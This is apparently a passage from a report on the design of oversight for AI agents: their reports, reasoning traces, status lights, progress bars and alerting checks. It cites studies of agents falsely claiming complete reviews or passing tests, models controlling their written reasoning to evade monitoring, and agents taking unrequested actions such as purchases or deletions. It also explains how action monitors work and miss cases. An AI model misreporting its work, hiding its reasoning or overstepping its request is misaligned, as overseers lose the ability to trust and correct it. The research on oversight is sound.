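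Agents also make false claims about how thoroughly they looked. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models to review sets of files small enough to read in full and to report what each review had covered. A file counted as opened if the agent saw even one line that appeared in no other file, but agents left at least one file unopened in 67.9 percent of 1,140 runs.

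| What the agent told the user in those incomplete runs | Share |
|---|---|
| Falsely claimed a complete review | 52.8% |
| Did not disclose the gap | 27.5% |
| Admitted the gap | 19.6% |

Smyth and colleagues had planted defects in the files. Agents that falsely claimed a full review missed 58 percent of the defects, while agents that had opened every file missed 32 percent. Agents that admitted they had not opened every file missed 77 percent, but their users knew the review was incomplete.

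The tasks were deliberately demanding because simpler ones did not reliably produce the behaviour, so these percentages don't apply to ordinary errands. A model's apparent honesty also depends heavily on the test. According to Digital Applied (2026), a vendor's blog, Anthropic's June 2026 system card gives Claude Fable 5 a rate of 4.6 percent for dishonest summaries of code, against 65.2 percent for the older Sonnet 4.6. In the file reviews, however, Fable 5 falsely claimed complete coverage in 39 of its 53 incomplete runs. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the next version, Fable 5.1, reports a further fall in false claims of completion. The improvement may well be real, but a company should test an agent's reports on the tasks its customers assign before relying on them.

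One plausible cause is how developers train agents. If the software or person grading an agent sees mainly its final message, a confident report of finished work will score well, and admitting that four files remain unread may lower the score. Smyth and colleagues did not test this explanation, but they note that OpenAI gave a similar one for false claims by its earlier model o3.

### Whether the stated reasoning is more reliable

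The reasoning an agent writes before it acts seems a better source than a report written afterwards, because the aquarium guess appeared only in the reasoning. But this reasoning is useful for oversight only if it is faithful, meaning it reflects how the agent reached its decision.

*Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) defines reasoning as faithful when the information that determines the answer passes from the request through the written reasoning to the answer. Reasoning is unfaithful if some of that information bypasses the written reasoning, so the text omits something that affected the decision. For example, if a ticket reseller's hidden text leads an agent to buy premium passes, and the agent writes only that they are good value, its reasoning is unfaithful.

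Experimenters can test for such shortcuts by adding a hint to a question and checking whether a model that uses the hint mentions it. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) cites a 2025 experiment in which reasoning models mentioned the hints they used less than 20 percent of the time. The paper itself argues that a task's difficulty affects how much the written reasoning contributes to the answer, so no single rate will apply to everything an agent does.

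With agents, the gap may lie between the reasoning and the decision. In the experiments in *Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason* (2026), agents carried out the decisions they stated but often failed to draw the right decision from their own reasoning. An operator who reads "I will buy the passes" can therefore expect a purchase, but the reasoning above that line may not support it. The measured rate of mismatch between statement and action varied tenfold depending on how the researchers extracted the decision from the text, which is a good reason to distrust any precise figure for faithfulness.

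Researchers can also look for signs of concealment inside a model. *Section 4a*, a summary of part of Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, reports that such methods regularly detected internal representations of rule-breaking and concealment while the model was breaking rules, even when its written reasoning showed no sign of either.

Newer models may make the problem harder. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra reports that the model controls its written reasoning better than its predecessor did and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1, which shares its weights with Fable 5.1, was among the most capable models it had tested at controlling what appears in its thinking. It took this as weak evidence that the model may be harder to monitor. OpenAI's evidence comes largely from tests in which it told the model to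 evade monitoring, and both companies were measuring what a model can do more than what it does in ordinary tasks such as booking tickets. Even so, a company shouldn't assume that written reasoning will stay as informative as it has been when it designs a display for ordinary users.

Users often don't see an agent's full reasoning. The summaries shown in place of Claude's reasoning are about a fifth as long as the original and can miss its substance, according to *Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs* (2026). A summary that short can easily omit a line such as "No youth price listed, I will assume about $25."

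The parent only needs to know that the $25 child's ticket price was a guess, so that she can look up the real one. She doesn't need a faithful account of everything that influenced the agent. Such an account matters more when the influence itself is the problem, as with the reseller's hidden text, but in those cases the agent's explanation is a poor source of evidence.

### Having a second model write or check the report

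One remedy is to have another model write the summary from the log. A model that didn't do the work is less likely to report the agent's intentions as results. Xu and colleagues found that when a model rewrote reports from the full record, at about the same total length, readers answered around 8 percentage points more of the questions correctly, but much of the gap remained.

The second model also has to decide what to leave out. *Write Once, Check Many* (2026) tested whether an auditor could use such summaries to find runs that broke a policy. On runs in which agents used a computer, the auditor scored 0.77 with a narrative summary and 0.90 with the raw record, which was eight times as long. The summaries covered what the agent did but dropped the contents of files and the output of commands, which contained the evidence. For another type of summary, adding the actions that had changed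 something recovered about three-quarters of the loss but made the summary nearly as long as the record. In a separate test where users could also act, summaries often left unclear whether the user or the agent had done something, which caused false alarms.

A second model summarising the aquarium run would need instructions to check the ticket pages in order to report the missing price for a child's ticket.

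The alternative is to keep the agent's report and have the second model check it. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich's failed validation shows that this can fail badly, but they used a small model from 2025. Yang and colleagues built a checker, FaithDetector, on GPT-6 Astra and told it which kinds of false claim to look for. Their published rates imply that, in a test on 2,356 claims, it caught about 420 of some 480 false or unsupported claims and wrongly flagged about 40 of nearly 1,900 sound ones. The instructions evidently matter as well as the model, because the same model caught 60 percent of the bad claims instead of 87 percent when it was given the reports and logs but asked only whether it could find any unfaithful claims.

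Some of FaithDetector's mistakes came from being too strict. One agent claimed that installing some software had created a file. FaithDetector rejected the claim because the agent hadn't looked for the file afterwards, even though that installation normally creates it. A bigger limitation is that the checker can only compare a claim with the record. If an aquarium's website shows an out-of-date price, an agent that reports it accurately will pass.

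### Linking claims to their evidence

Software can show the operator the evidence for each claim instead of asking them to trust a second model's verdict. *LEDGER* (Kim, Miao and Liu, 2026) presents a tool that does this for technical work. The tool copies the agent's messages, actions and results as they happen. A model then groups these records into units of work and connects them with labelled links, such as "uses", "produces", "checked by" and "supports". A reviewer can follow the links from a claim in the final report back to a file, a table or a test.

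In the aquarium run, the claim "The passes were cheaper" would link back to the comparison of $380 with $370. That comparison used an adult price from the ticket page, a pass price from the membership page and a child's price with no source. The parent needs to know that the source is missing, and a design like this could show her without making her read the steps in order. But LEDGER's display is a network of boxes and arrows for technical reviewers. A consumer product could reduce it to a sentence under the claim, such as "One of the three prices has no source."

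Kim and colleagues demonstrate LEDGER on two examples. In one, an agent added a function to a programming library, and its tests passed. The agent later noticed that the function mishandled missing data, fixed the function and reran the tests. In its final report, the agent mentioned one successful test run, while the links showed which test had checked which part. Kim and colleagues did not test whether reviewers find more errors with these links, and earlier displays that linked claims to screenshots gave no clear improvement. They acknowledge that the links are a model's interpretation and can be wrong or incomplete, and they advise reviewers to treat the network as an aid and keep the original records available.

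Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich suggest linking each claim about an outcome to the action that verified it, and marking claims that no action verified. This would expose a claim that tests had passed when none had run, but probably not a claim based on tests that covered too little. In a worked example from *DecepEval* (2026), an agent reported "All tests passing" and declared its work ready for release without having changed the faulty code. The tests it could see covered only whether the program loaded and how it handled empty input, so they never reached the fault.

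### Marking claims that lack evidence

Marks take less effort to use than links, since the operator only has to notice that a sentence looks different. How well they work depends on how often they are wrong. Chen, Yu and Wang (2026), in *Evidence-Ledger Adjudication for Claim-Evidence Traceability*, tested an AI system that flags written claims whose evidence is missing, mixed or contradictory. It flagged 1,270 of 1,435 such claims (89 percent), but also 295 of 900 claims that the evidence did support.

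At that rate of false marks, a report with five sound claims would carry at least one mark 86 percent of the time, if errors on different claims are independent. With FaithDetector's rate, the figure would be 11 percent. One test used general factual claims and the other used reports on programming, so the difference doesn't prove that one method is better. But a user who finds warnings on most correct reports will soon stop reading them.

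Software could avoid some of these problems by marking only claims that involve money, dates or completed transactions. It could check many of these without using a model to judge the evidence. For example, it could look for an order number on the shop's confirmation page and, if there is none, print "no order number found" beside "I bought the passes". This wouldn't help with the guessed price, but it would catch the failed payment that an agent reports as a purchase.

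### Comparing the plan with what happened

Since reports tend to describe what the agent planned rather than what it did, Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich also suggest showing which planned steps have a matching action and which actions were not in the plan. This could expose an agent that bought the passes when it had planned only to compare prices.

Comparing an agent's plan with its log would be a weak warning of trouble, though, because agents routinely drop planned steps. On average, 87 percent of what they did also had no counterpart in a stated plan, mainly because the plans were much shorter than the logs. The plan itself is not always clear. In the 535 sessions where an agent wrote both a task list and a prose plan, the two agreed poorly, because the list usually followed the user's request and the prose described the next few steps in the code. A display that marked every difference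 would mostly mark sensible adjustments, so it should mark only the differences that matter to the operator, such as an unplanned payment.

Nor would the comparison reveal the guessed price, since an agent that guesses follows the same steps as one that finds the price.

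## Status lights, progress displays and other activity indicators

Users can read an activity indicator at a glance, unlike a report or a trace. It can show whether the agent is active, its state, its progress, and what it is accessing or changing. Software can work out all of these from records it already keeps. An indicator can also show whether the agent has gone off task, which users most need to know, but software can't work that out from those records.

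Suppose the agent's plan for the aquarium has five items: find the ticket prices, find the pass prices, compare them, choose, and buy. It has just guessed the child's price and ticked off the first item.

| What an indicator can show | Where the software gets it | Reading just after the guess |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the agent is active | Time of its latest action | Active |
| What state it is in | Type of the latest event, such as a page load or a question to the user | Working |
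| How far it has got | Finished items in the plan, divided by all items | 1 of 5 |
| What it is touching | Web address or file name in the latest action | The aquarium's ticket page |
| Whether it has gone off task | No record contains this | None |

If the agent had found the real price, every entry in the right-hand column would be the same.

Whether an agent is off task depends on what the user wanted. A $370 payment on an aquarium's website is correct if a parent asked the agent to buy passes, but not if she asked only for a comparison, and the log entry is the same in both cases. A second model can check the log against the request and judge whether the agent is on task, but a status light based on that judgment will sometimes be wrong.

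Explicit rules are easier to check. If the parent has forbidden payments above $50, the software can detect a larger payment without judgement and light a warning. But few parents would think to make a rule about guessing a child's ticket price.

Showing what the agent is accessing can also expose some mistakes. The parent might see a ticket reseller's address where she expected the aquarium's, or a checkout page when she had asked only for a comparison. But she has to look at the right moment and know that the address is wrong.

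### What current products show

The indicators in programmers' tools mostly show that the agent is running. Grella (2026), in *The Signal Rail*, surveyed four of them in August 2026. The command-line version of OpenAI's Codex has five written labels (starting, ready, working, waiting and thinking) but uses the same spinner for all of them, so a user too far away to read the label can tell little more than that the spinner is moving. Google's Gemini CLI has fixed icons in the window title and a single spinner, which freezes while the agent waits for the user to confirm something. Codemux and tmux-agent-indicator monitor other companies' agents. Codemux distinguishes four states and tmux-agent-indicator three, mainly by colour.

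GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant with an agent mode, also uses sound. *Screen Reader Users in the Vibe Coding Era* (Chen, Qiu and colleagues, 2025) reports that Copilot plays a continuous sound while it prepares a response. In agent mode, it repeats "Working" and "Progress", and when it needs permission to run a command, it announces "Action required: Run command in terminal".

Amazon's guidance lists twelve signals for the light ring on its Echo speakers, which are made for ordinary households. Pulsing yellow, for example, means a notification. In a 2021 test by Kunchay and Abdullah, which Grella cites, 1,006 smart-speaker users correctly identified only about 37 percent of the light patterns.

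Part of the problem may be that a light can't convey much. Chris Harrison and colleagues designed 24 ways for a single small light to behave, to convey eleven states of a device. According to Grella, people could distinguish five categories among the eleven states, and none of the patterns worked well for showing that the device was unable to do something. An agent that can't find a price therefore needs to tell the user in words.

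### Whether people notice a small light

A laptop's webcam light comes on when the camera is recording. *Somebody's Watching Me?* (Portnoff, Lee and colleagues, 2015) tested how many people notice the light. The researchers told 98 people that the study was about how people do tasks on a laptop, and had each of them read, write an essay, play a game or watch a talk. During the task, the camera recorded for ten seconds and a blue light came on beside the lens.

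When the researchers asked afterwards whether anything unexpected had happened, 28 percent of participants mentioned the light or the camera. Given a list of possible events, 45 percent ticked the light. In the recordings, about half of the participants looked at the camera, all within four seconds, which supports the higher figure. But when the light came on again while the same people were filling in a paper questionnaire in front of the laptop, only 5 percent ticked it. A parent cooking in the same room as her laptop is in much the same position as the people filling in the questionnaire.

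In a second experiment with 81 people, some participants also got a large, see-through red camera symbol that blinked three times across the whole screen and then kept blinking in the corner. The table shows participants' answers from the list of possible events.

| Indicator and activity | Noticed the indicator | Said the camera had recorded |
|---|---|---|
| Blue light, watching a talk | 41% | 38% |
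| Red symbol, watching a talk | 93% | 25% |
| Blue light, paper questionnaire | 5% | 5% |
| Red symbol, paper questionnaire | 59% | 18% |

The large symbol made people much more likely to notice that something had happened, but not significantly more likely to realise what it was. Several remembered red arrows or shapes. Some may have ticked only one item on the list when they could have ticked two, so the right-hand column probably understates how many understood.

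People can also notice an indicator light and dismiss it. In a separate survey of 492 people, 19 had seen their webcam light come on when they weren't using the camera, and 18 of them attributed it to normal behaviour or human error. A user who sees her agent on an unfamiliar website could dismiss it just as easily, because she expects it to visit pages she doesn't know.

The webcam light was on for only ten seconds, whereas an agent's border or spinner stays on throughout a run, so users have more chances to see it. But it shows only that the agent is running. Users also have to notice when the indicator changes, and that change may be no easier to see than the webcam light was.

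### Signs that disappear

A company might put a green "on task" badge on its agent's window and remove it if the agent goes off task. Research on web browsers suggests that few people would notice the badge was missing.

Schechter, Dhamija and colleagues (2007), in *The Emperor's New Security Indicators*, asked 67 customers of one bank to do simple tasks on its website, such as looking up the date of their last statement. The researchers removed signs of safety one at a time, starting with the padlock and the "https" in the address, which show that a connection is encrypted. With those gone, all 63 people whose behaviour the researchers could verify still entered their passwords.

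Next the researchers removed the site image, a picture chosen by each customer, which the bank displayed to prove its login page was genuine. The bank had repeatedly told customers not to log in without it. The researchers replaced the image with a notice that the feature was being upgraded, in which "maintenance" was misspelled. Fifty-eight of 60 people logged in, including 23 of the 25 who were using their own accounts.

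Finally, a full-page warning replaced the login page, and 27 of 57 people (47 percent) refused to go on, compared with 3 percent when the image was missing. Everyone met the three clues in the same order, so the earlier clues may have made some people suspicious before they saw the warning.

Thompson, Shelton and colleagues (2019), in *The Web's Identity Crisis*, tested the effect of a missing sign on a far larger scale. At the time, Google's Chrome browser showed a verified company name beside the address of some websites. For two weeks, Chrome hid the name from 1 percent of users of its main version, and another 1 percent, who still saw it, served as a comparison group. Each group included millions of people.

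Hiding the name made almost no difference. On the affected sites, people submitted 43.49 forms per 100 page visits without the name and 43.45 with it. They were also about as likely to accept Chrome's offer to fill in a saved credit card number, and they did not leave the pages more often. They opened the panel behind the label less often, but this may be because a large label attracts accidental clicks. One of the 20 most visited sites had fewer visits per user without the name.

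These websites were genuine, and users may have recognised them in other ways, so ignoring the missing name did no harm. The experiment didn't test how they would react to a site that also looked suspicious. In a related survey, the researchers showed people a PayPal or HSBC login page with the wrong country code beside the company name. No more than 8 percent of the Americans and 5 percent of the Britons in any group mentioned the code. One participant wrote, "I never noticed the MX on a PayPal page, but it seems legit."

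People struggle to notice a missing sign because they have to remember that it should be there and check for it without a prompt. Thompson and colleagues therefore recommend active warnings of danger over passive signs of safety. Their slides contrast a car's "check engine" light with an imaginary "engine OK" light. Similarly, according to Grella, guidelines that Boeing, Douglas and Lockheed wrote for the US aviation regulator in 1981 call for a quiet, dark flight deck when everything is working normally.

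A product that can judge whether its agent is off task should show a warning when something seems wrong, instead of removing a sign that all is well. The drawback is that an unlit warning light can mean either that nothing is wrong or that the software has stopped checking. Cars address this by briefly lighting their warning lamps at ignition. An agent product could similarly state at the start of a run what it will check.

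When a spinner stops, users also have to notice that something is missing. For *ParallelPilot* (2026), Long, Shi and colleagues interviewed 14 developers who run several coding agents at once. Some watched for a spinner or blinking dot to stop, and periodically discovered that an agent had been waiting for an answer to a question nobody had seen. They most consistently missed errors and requests for clarification, both of which needed an immediate response. Gemini CLI's frozen spinner has the same weakness. An agent that is waiting should display something new, such as the question itself.

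### How a progress bar can reassure wrongly

A progress bar shows finished work as a share of all the work. When a computer copies 200 files, the total is known and every copied file counts towards what the user wanted. But an agent usually writes its own plan, so a bar based on that plan measures progress towards the agent's version of the goal. If the user wants prices compared for four visits and the agent plans to compare them for only one, the bar still fills steadily to 100 percent.

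A guess can even make the progress bar look better. If the agent keeps searching for the child's price, the bar stays at 0 of 5, and after several minutes the parent may wonder what is wrong. If the agent wrongly guesses $25, it can tick off the first item and move on, and it would appear to the parent to be working properly.

The way a progress bar moves can also change how long people think a wait lasted, and designers could produce this effect deliberately, according to experiments by Harrison and colleagues that Grella cites. The experiments did not test whether a progress bar makes people less likely to catch an agent's mistakes. It is reasonable to infer that it does, because people in the earlier study of finished runs seemed surer of wrong answers that had green ticks beside the requirements.

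A progress bar also needs a stable total, but coding agents in the earlier analysis of real sessions dropped more than a quarter of their planned steps. A display could instead count the facts the task needs. The aquarium comparison needs an adult price, a price for each child and a price for the passes. If the software counts only prices it can trace to a web page, "3 of 4 prices found" would stay at 3 after the agent's guess.

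### Three designs for agents in the background

Signal Rail, ParallelPilot and Calm Agent are recent designs for users who want to follow an agent while doing something else. Only ParallelPilot has been tested in an experiment with users.

Grella's Signal Rail shows an agent's state in a single row of characters in a terminal, the text window where programmers type commands. Each of its twelve states has a written label and its own way of moving. The left part of the row is for input, the middle for processing and the right for output. When the agent is listening, a shape spreads on the left. When it is thinking, a marker crosses the middle, and when it is waiting, everything freezes except one pulsing mark. An error leaves gaps in the row. The patterns differ even without colour.

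The aim is for people to recognise the state from the pattern alone after a short introduction. Grella has not tested this with users. He checked that versions of the software in three programming languages drew exactly the same frames in 888 test cases, which shows only that the display is consistent. A survey on light strips for self-driving cars gives some reason to doubt that people will read the patterns correctly, because respondents interpreted the direction of a moving light as the opposite of what the designers meant.

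Signal Rail's most useful feature for other products is its rules against inventing information. It shows a percentage only when the software reports real progress, and it never animates an idle agent as if it were working. Grella left the warning state out of his own voice agent because it had no real source of warnings. By the same reasoning, a product that can't judge whether its agent is on task shouldn't have a light that claims to show this. But these rules wouldn't prevent the misleading progress bar, since the agent really has finished the items it ticked off.

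ParallelPilot is a web page that runs beside a developer's coding agents. It helps plan the work, keeps a log and shows each task as a card on a dashboard. A card is blue while the agent is running and green when it reports that it has finished. If the agent needs attention, the card turns yellow, blinks and shows the agent's question.

Long and colleagues tested ParallelPilot with 16 developers. Each developer worked on six small programming tasks with ParallelPilot and six others with their usual kind of tools, with up to 20 minutes for each set. They finished an average of 5.69 tasks with ParallelPilot and 4.19 without it. The table shows how they rated themselves on a scale from 1 to 7.

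| Participants' rating | Without ParallelPilot | With ParallelPilot |
|---|---|---|
| Noticed when agents finished or needed them | 3.63 | 6.19 |
| Had a clear picture of overall progress | 3.44 | 6.06 |
| Felt in control | 3.94 | 4.31 |
| Succeeded in redirecting the agent | 3.94 | 4.13 |

The gains in noticing and in following progress were statistically significant, but the differences in control and redirection were not. Nine participants said ParallelPilot made no difference to how easily they could verify the agents' work, four said it made verification easier, and three said it made verification harder. One described "a tendency to just keep going forward" and was less likely to inspect the work deeply. Long and colleagues conclude that an agent's work may still need a proper inspection even when the agent looks busy or reports completion.

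The dashboard may have contributed less than these results suggest, because participants also had the planning tool, which could explain much of the extra work they finished. The ratings show what people thought they noticed, and the researchers did not plant mistakes to test whether they would catch them. The participants were also programmers with several screens who were supposed to be supervising. Still, it makes sense that showing which agents are finished, stalled or waiting would help people respond to them without helping people judge the agents' work.

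*Calm Agent* (Jin, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes Orvlet, a prototype for people who are busy with other work and give an agent only a few seconds at a time. Orvlet shows each task as a small "pill" at the edge of the screen, with a label, a status and a main control. The pill fades after three seconds if nothing needs attention. Pointing at it opens a card with more detail. Questions from the agent also appear at the edge of the screen and stay until the user reads or dismisses them.

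A question that stays on the screen is clearly better than a spinner that stops. Fading the indicator is riskier. It reduces distraction but makes an already small sign harder to see, and it relies on the software to determine when nothing needs attention. If an agent guessed a price without asking, for example, its status pill would fade as usual.

Behind each pill, Orvlet keeps a record of the task's goal, constraints, current state, available actions and history. A model would need much of this information to judge whether the agent was still on task. Orvlet already checks some outcomes, such as whether music is playing, but that is easier than judging whether a pass suits a family. Jin and colleagues demonstrate the design with music, clocks, share prices and a count of a software project's fans, and report no user study. Mistakes in these tasks would do little harm and mostly be obvious,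 so the examples are little evidence of how the design would handle a purchase.

### Operators who use screen readers

Blind people and many people with low vision use screen readers, which read the screen's contents aloud or send them to a braille display. A sighted user who misses a status line can look back at it, but a spoken notice is gone once the screen reader has read it. It also competes with whatever else the person is listening to.

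In the screen-reader study by Chen and colleagues, 16 programmers, 13 of them totally blind, had a tutorial on GitHub Copilot and then used it in their own work for two weeks. In agent mode, some notices were so short that they were easy to miss. One participant said, "Status notifications are brief. If I miss them, I don't know what happened." Other notices kept repeating. One person who was trying to check text the agent had written kept hearing "Progress" over it and had to listen to the same sentence again.

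The constant notices also made the important ones easy to miss. When Copilot wanted permission to run a command, it announced that action was required and then went back to saying "Progress", so people couldn't tell that it was waiting for them. One participant told the interviewer, "You are my accessibility feature," because the researchers had to explain what was happening so often.

Sounds without words helped some people. One liked Copilot's continuous sound because he could do other work until it stopped, whereas with Cursor, another assistant, he had to keep checking. But others confused the sound effects or forgot what they meant. Sound is also easy to ignore. One participant who worked in other programs while the agent ran tried to ignore the sounds, and wanted to hear from the agent only when he had to do something.

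Participants also missed errors shown elsewhere on the screen. Copilot's message list indicated success while the terminal showed an error, and one participant found the error only after the interviewer pointed it out. Another participant's agent chose whether to import data by row or by column without asking, a mistake similar to the guessed ticket price. The code ran, and he discovered the mistake only when he reviewed the code carefully. A better progress notice would not have revealed it.

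Signal Rail would not help these users either. Grella acknowledges that a screen reader would skip the moving row or read out the names of its symbols, and he proposes a separate channel that announces each change of state once, in words. That would stop the repetition, but users could still miss notices. Chen and colleagues suggest a keyboard shortcut that reads out what the agent is doing and whether it needs anything, and a "do not disturb" mode that allows only notices requiring action. They have not tested either, but the two would work well together, because users who can check the status at any time lose less by silencing routine notices. The shortcut could also read out anything the agent had assumed, such as "Comparing prices. Child's ticket estimated at $25. No action needed yet."

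## Alerts that call the operator back

A status light helps only someone who looks at it. An alert should reach the parent while she is writing her letter or cooking, before the agent does something she would have stopped. The software therefore has to detect possible problems itself, usually by checking each action just before the agent carries it out.

### How a check compares an action with the request

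Such a check has to decide whether an action is aligned. *When Actions Go Off-Task* (Ning, Jones and colleagues, 2026) defines an aligned action as one that serves the user's instruction and nobody else's, has no consequences the user did not authorise or want, and could reasonably help to complete the task. An aligned action can still be slow or unsuccessful, such as looking for the child's price on the wrong page of the aquarium's website. Buying passes when the parent asked only for a comparison is not aligned.

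A check can draw on several kinds of information.

| What the check uses | What might raise an alert | How the software decides |
|---|---|---|
| The request | The agent opens the checkout, though the parent asked only for a comparison | A model judges |
| Permitted sites or files | The agent opens a ticket reseller's website | It looks up the address in a list |
| A spending limit | The basket comes to $370 and the limit is $300 | It compares two numbers |
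| Reversibility | The agent is about to buy passes that the aquarium won't refund | A fixed rule covers known actions such as payments, and a model judges the rest |

Software can enforce a list or a spending limit without a language model. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) gives the example of a rule that detects when an agent writes outside an allowed folder. Such a rule is rarely wrong about what happened, but somebody has to set the right limit beforehand.

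Google's Chrome browser combines both approaches. *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome* (Parker, 2025) describes a separate model that compares each action the agent proposes with the user's goal and can veto it. This model receives a description of the action but no web content, so text an attacker planted on a page can't reach it directly. Chrome also limits the agent to websites relevant to the task. It asks the user before the agent visits certain sensitive sites, such as banks, or signs in with a saved password, and it tries to pause before the agent makes a purchase or sends a message.

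The check in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, receives the user's messages and the agent's commands. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that the company withholds the agent's explanations because a persuasive one might affect the check's decision. Anything the user didn't ask for counts as unauthorised. When one user said "cancel my job", the agent picked the job with the most similar name and tried to delete it. The check is designed to block this, since the user never said which job.

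That agent guessed, as the aquarium agent did, but its guess appeared in the command. The aquarium agent's guess of $25 for a child's ticket appears only in its reasoning, which neither check receives. The payment goes to the right website for the passes the parent asked for. Chrome would probably still pause because it is a payment, and the parent would then need the page in front of her to show that the price was a guess.

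### Why most alerts are false

Suppose an agent takes 500 actions and two of them are off task. The check catches 90 percent of off-task actions and wrongly flags 5 percent of the others. On average it raises 0.9 × 2 = 1.8 true alerts and 0.05 × 498 = 24.9 false ones, so only about 7 percent of its alerts (1.8 of 26.7) are correct.

In general, if *b* is the share of actions that are off task, *d* the share of those that the check catches, and *f* the share of sound actions that it wrongly flags, the share of alerts that are right is

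*bd* / (*bd* + (1 − *b*)*f*)

Catching every off-task action would barely help, as it would raise the share from 6.7 to 7.4 percent. Reducing false alarms helps much more.

| False-alarm rate | False alerts in the run | Share of alerts that are right |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 24.9 | 7% |
| 1% | 5.0 | 27% |
| 0.4% | 2.0 | 47% |
| 0.1% | 0.5 | 78% |

For half the alerts to be right, the false-alarm rate has to be 1.8 / 498, or about 0.36 percent.

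Published test results can hide this problem, because researchers often test checks on sets of actions in which errors are common. Ning and colleagues had people label 2,264 actions, of which 1,000 were off task. The best version of their own check caught 76.8 percent of the off-task actions, and 89.9 percent of its alerts were correct, so it wrongly flagged about 7 percent of the sound actions. In the 500-action job, the same check would raise about 34 false alerts and 1.5 true ones, so only about 4 percent of its alerts would be correct. About half of the alerts from two older checks were wrong even on this test, where flagging actions at random would have been right 44 percent of the time.

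Anthropic reduced false alarms by adding a second check. A fast first stage wrongly flagged 8.5 percent of harmless actions in a sample of 10,000 from its own staff. A slower stage then reconsidered only the flagged actions, which cut the rate to 0.4 percent. However, on 52 real cases in which an agent had overstepped its instructions, the second stage raised the share missed from 6.6 to 17 percent. With so few cases, the true miss rate after both stages could be anywhere from about 9 to 30 percent. In the 500-action job, these rates would give 1.7 true alerts and 2.0 false ones.

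In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the check detected the danger but wrongly treated it as something the user had agreed to. This could easily happen to a parent who says "sort out the aquarium", which may or may not cover a purchase. BestHub's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* describes a stress test of the same product using deliberately vague requests. The product missed 115 of the 142 actions it should have blocked and blocked 22 of the 111 it should have allowed. A language model did most of the labelling, and the tasks were meant to be hard, so those rates don't apply to everyday use. But they suggest that a low error rate on a company's own traffic may not carry over to users who phrase things loosely.

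An alert can go to the agent before it goes to a person. When Anthropic's check blocks an action, the agent gets the reason and tries another way, and the user hears about it only after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session. Ning and colleagues' similar system flagged 16 percent of the agent's steps, and the agent corrected 78 percent of those after feedback. A false alarm then uses a few seconds of computing time instead of the parent's attention. But she may never learn that her agent tried to buy from a reseller, which could be a good reason to watch the rest of the run more closely.

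### When an interruption is worth its cost

Even an alert that is probably right can cost more than it saves. Raising one makes sense when

*p* × *h* × *L* > *c*

where *p* is the chance that the agent has made an error, *h* is the chance that the operator then prevents the loss, *L* is the loss, and *c* is the cost of interrupting her. The computer scientist Eric Horvitz proposed expected-utility models for single decisions of this kind, as Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025), in *When Should Users Check?*, note.

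Suppose an alert takes three minutes of the parent's time, including the time to get back into her letter. That time is worth $1 at her earlier rate of $2 for six minutes. If 7 percent of alerts are right and she prevents half of the losses they warn about, an alert is worth sending only when *L* is above 1 / (0.07 × 0.5), or about $29. That includes the $400 mistake in the holiday booking but not the $10 overpayment at the aquarium. If half of the alerts were right, the limit would fall to $4, and the overpayment would be worth an alert too.

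The chance that she prevents the loss doesn't stay fixed, because people read the fiftieth alert less carefully than the first. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, models a reviewer's reliability as

*h* = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, *n* − *C*))

where *n* is the number of alerts the person has reviewed so far and *C* is the number she can review before she tires. With a capacity of 25, she is perfectly reliable up to the 25th alert, catches half of the dangerous actions at the 50th, and catches a fifth from the 65th on.

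Turan applied this formula to 125 actions by coding agents, 83 of which needed approval or should never have run. An action could get through because the check didn't flag it or because the tired reviewer approved it.

| Reviewer's capacity | Best share of actions to send her | Danger let through at that share | Danger let through if she sees everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
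| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

At every capacity, sending the operator everything let more danger through than sending her a selection. Turan states that this result follows from the assumed formula and is not yet evidence about real people. The actions were also unusually hard for a check to judge, so the overall levels of danger let through are higher than they would be in ordinary use.

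Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a study in which 1,053 paid testers did programming work with an agent that regularly asked for permission. In each session, the company replaced one request with a clearly dangerous command. Testers refused about 17 percent of these commands early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more requests. The automatic check blocked 89 percent of them regardless of session length.

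So *h* fell by about two-thirds, and it started far below the perfect reliability that Turan assumes. But the testers weren't working on their own projects, and most requests concerned routine commands. The parent would probably read an alert more carefully if it appeared once a week and concerned their own money.

Turan treats letting a catastrophic action through as 50 times as bad as a false alarm. With that ratio, the system should alert a perfectly attentive person whenever *p* is above 1/50, or 2 percent. The threshold rises to 12 percent if *h* is 0.17 and to 40 percent if *h* is 0.05. A company that sets its threshold for an attentive reader will therefore send a tired reader many alerts that aren't worth sending.

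The rule for a single alert also leaves out how that alert affects the user's response to later ones. If the agent interrupts the parent at noon over an unfamiliar delivery option, she may be quicker to dismiss a warning about the $400 holiday mistake at three o'clock. *c* should include this effect, which grows with the number of decisions still to come.

### Responding to alarms and relying on silence

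The psychologist Joachim Meyer distinguished two ways of depending on an alarm. People can respond when it sounds, and they can rely on its silence instead of checking for themselves. Users may ignore an alert after a dozen false alarms, and they may stop looking at the agent's panel after months of useful alerts.

The bigger danger for the parent is relying on the absence of alerts. The guessed price raises no alert, and if she believes the software would have alerted her to any problem, she has less reason to look at the comparison than if it didn't send alerts at all. She can see that an alert about a delivery option was false, but she gets no notice of errors the check missed, so her experience teaches her only about false alerts.

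A more sensitive check misses fewer problems but raises more false alarms. Experiments by Stephen Dixon, Christopher Wickens and Jason McCarley in 2007 suggest that this trade is worse than it looks, because false alarms made people both respond less to alerts and rely less on the absence of alerts, while misses seemed only to reduce that reliance.

Wickens and Dixon also pooled 20 studies of imperfect diagnostic aids that year and concluded that people did worse with an aid than without one if its reliability was below about 70 percent. *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting*, a study of cockpit alerts, puts the threshold near 75 percent and adds that people may keep relying on a less reliable aid even when they would do better to ignore it.

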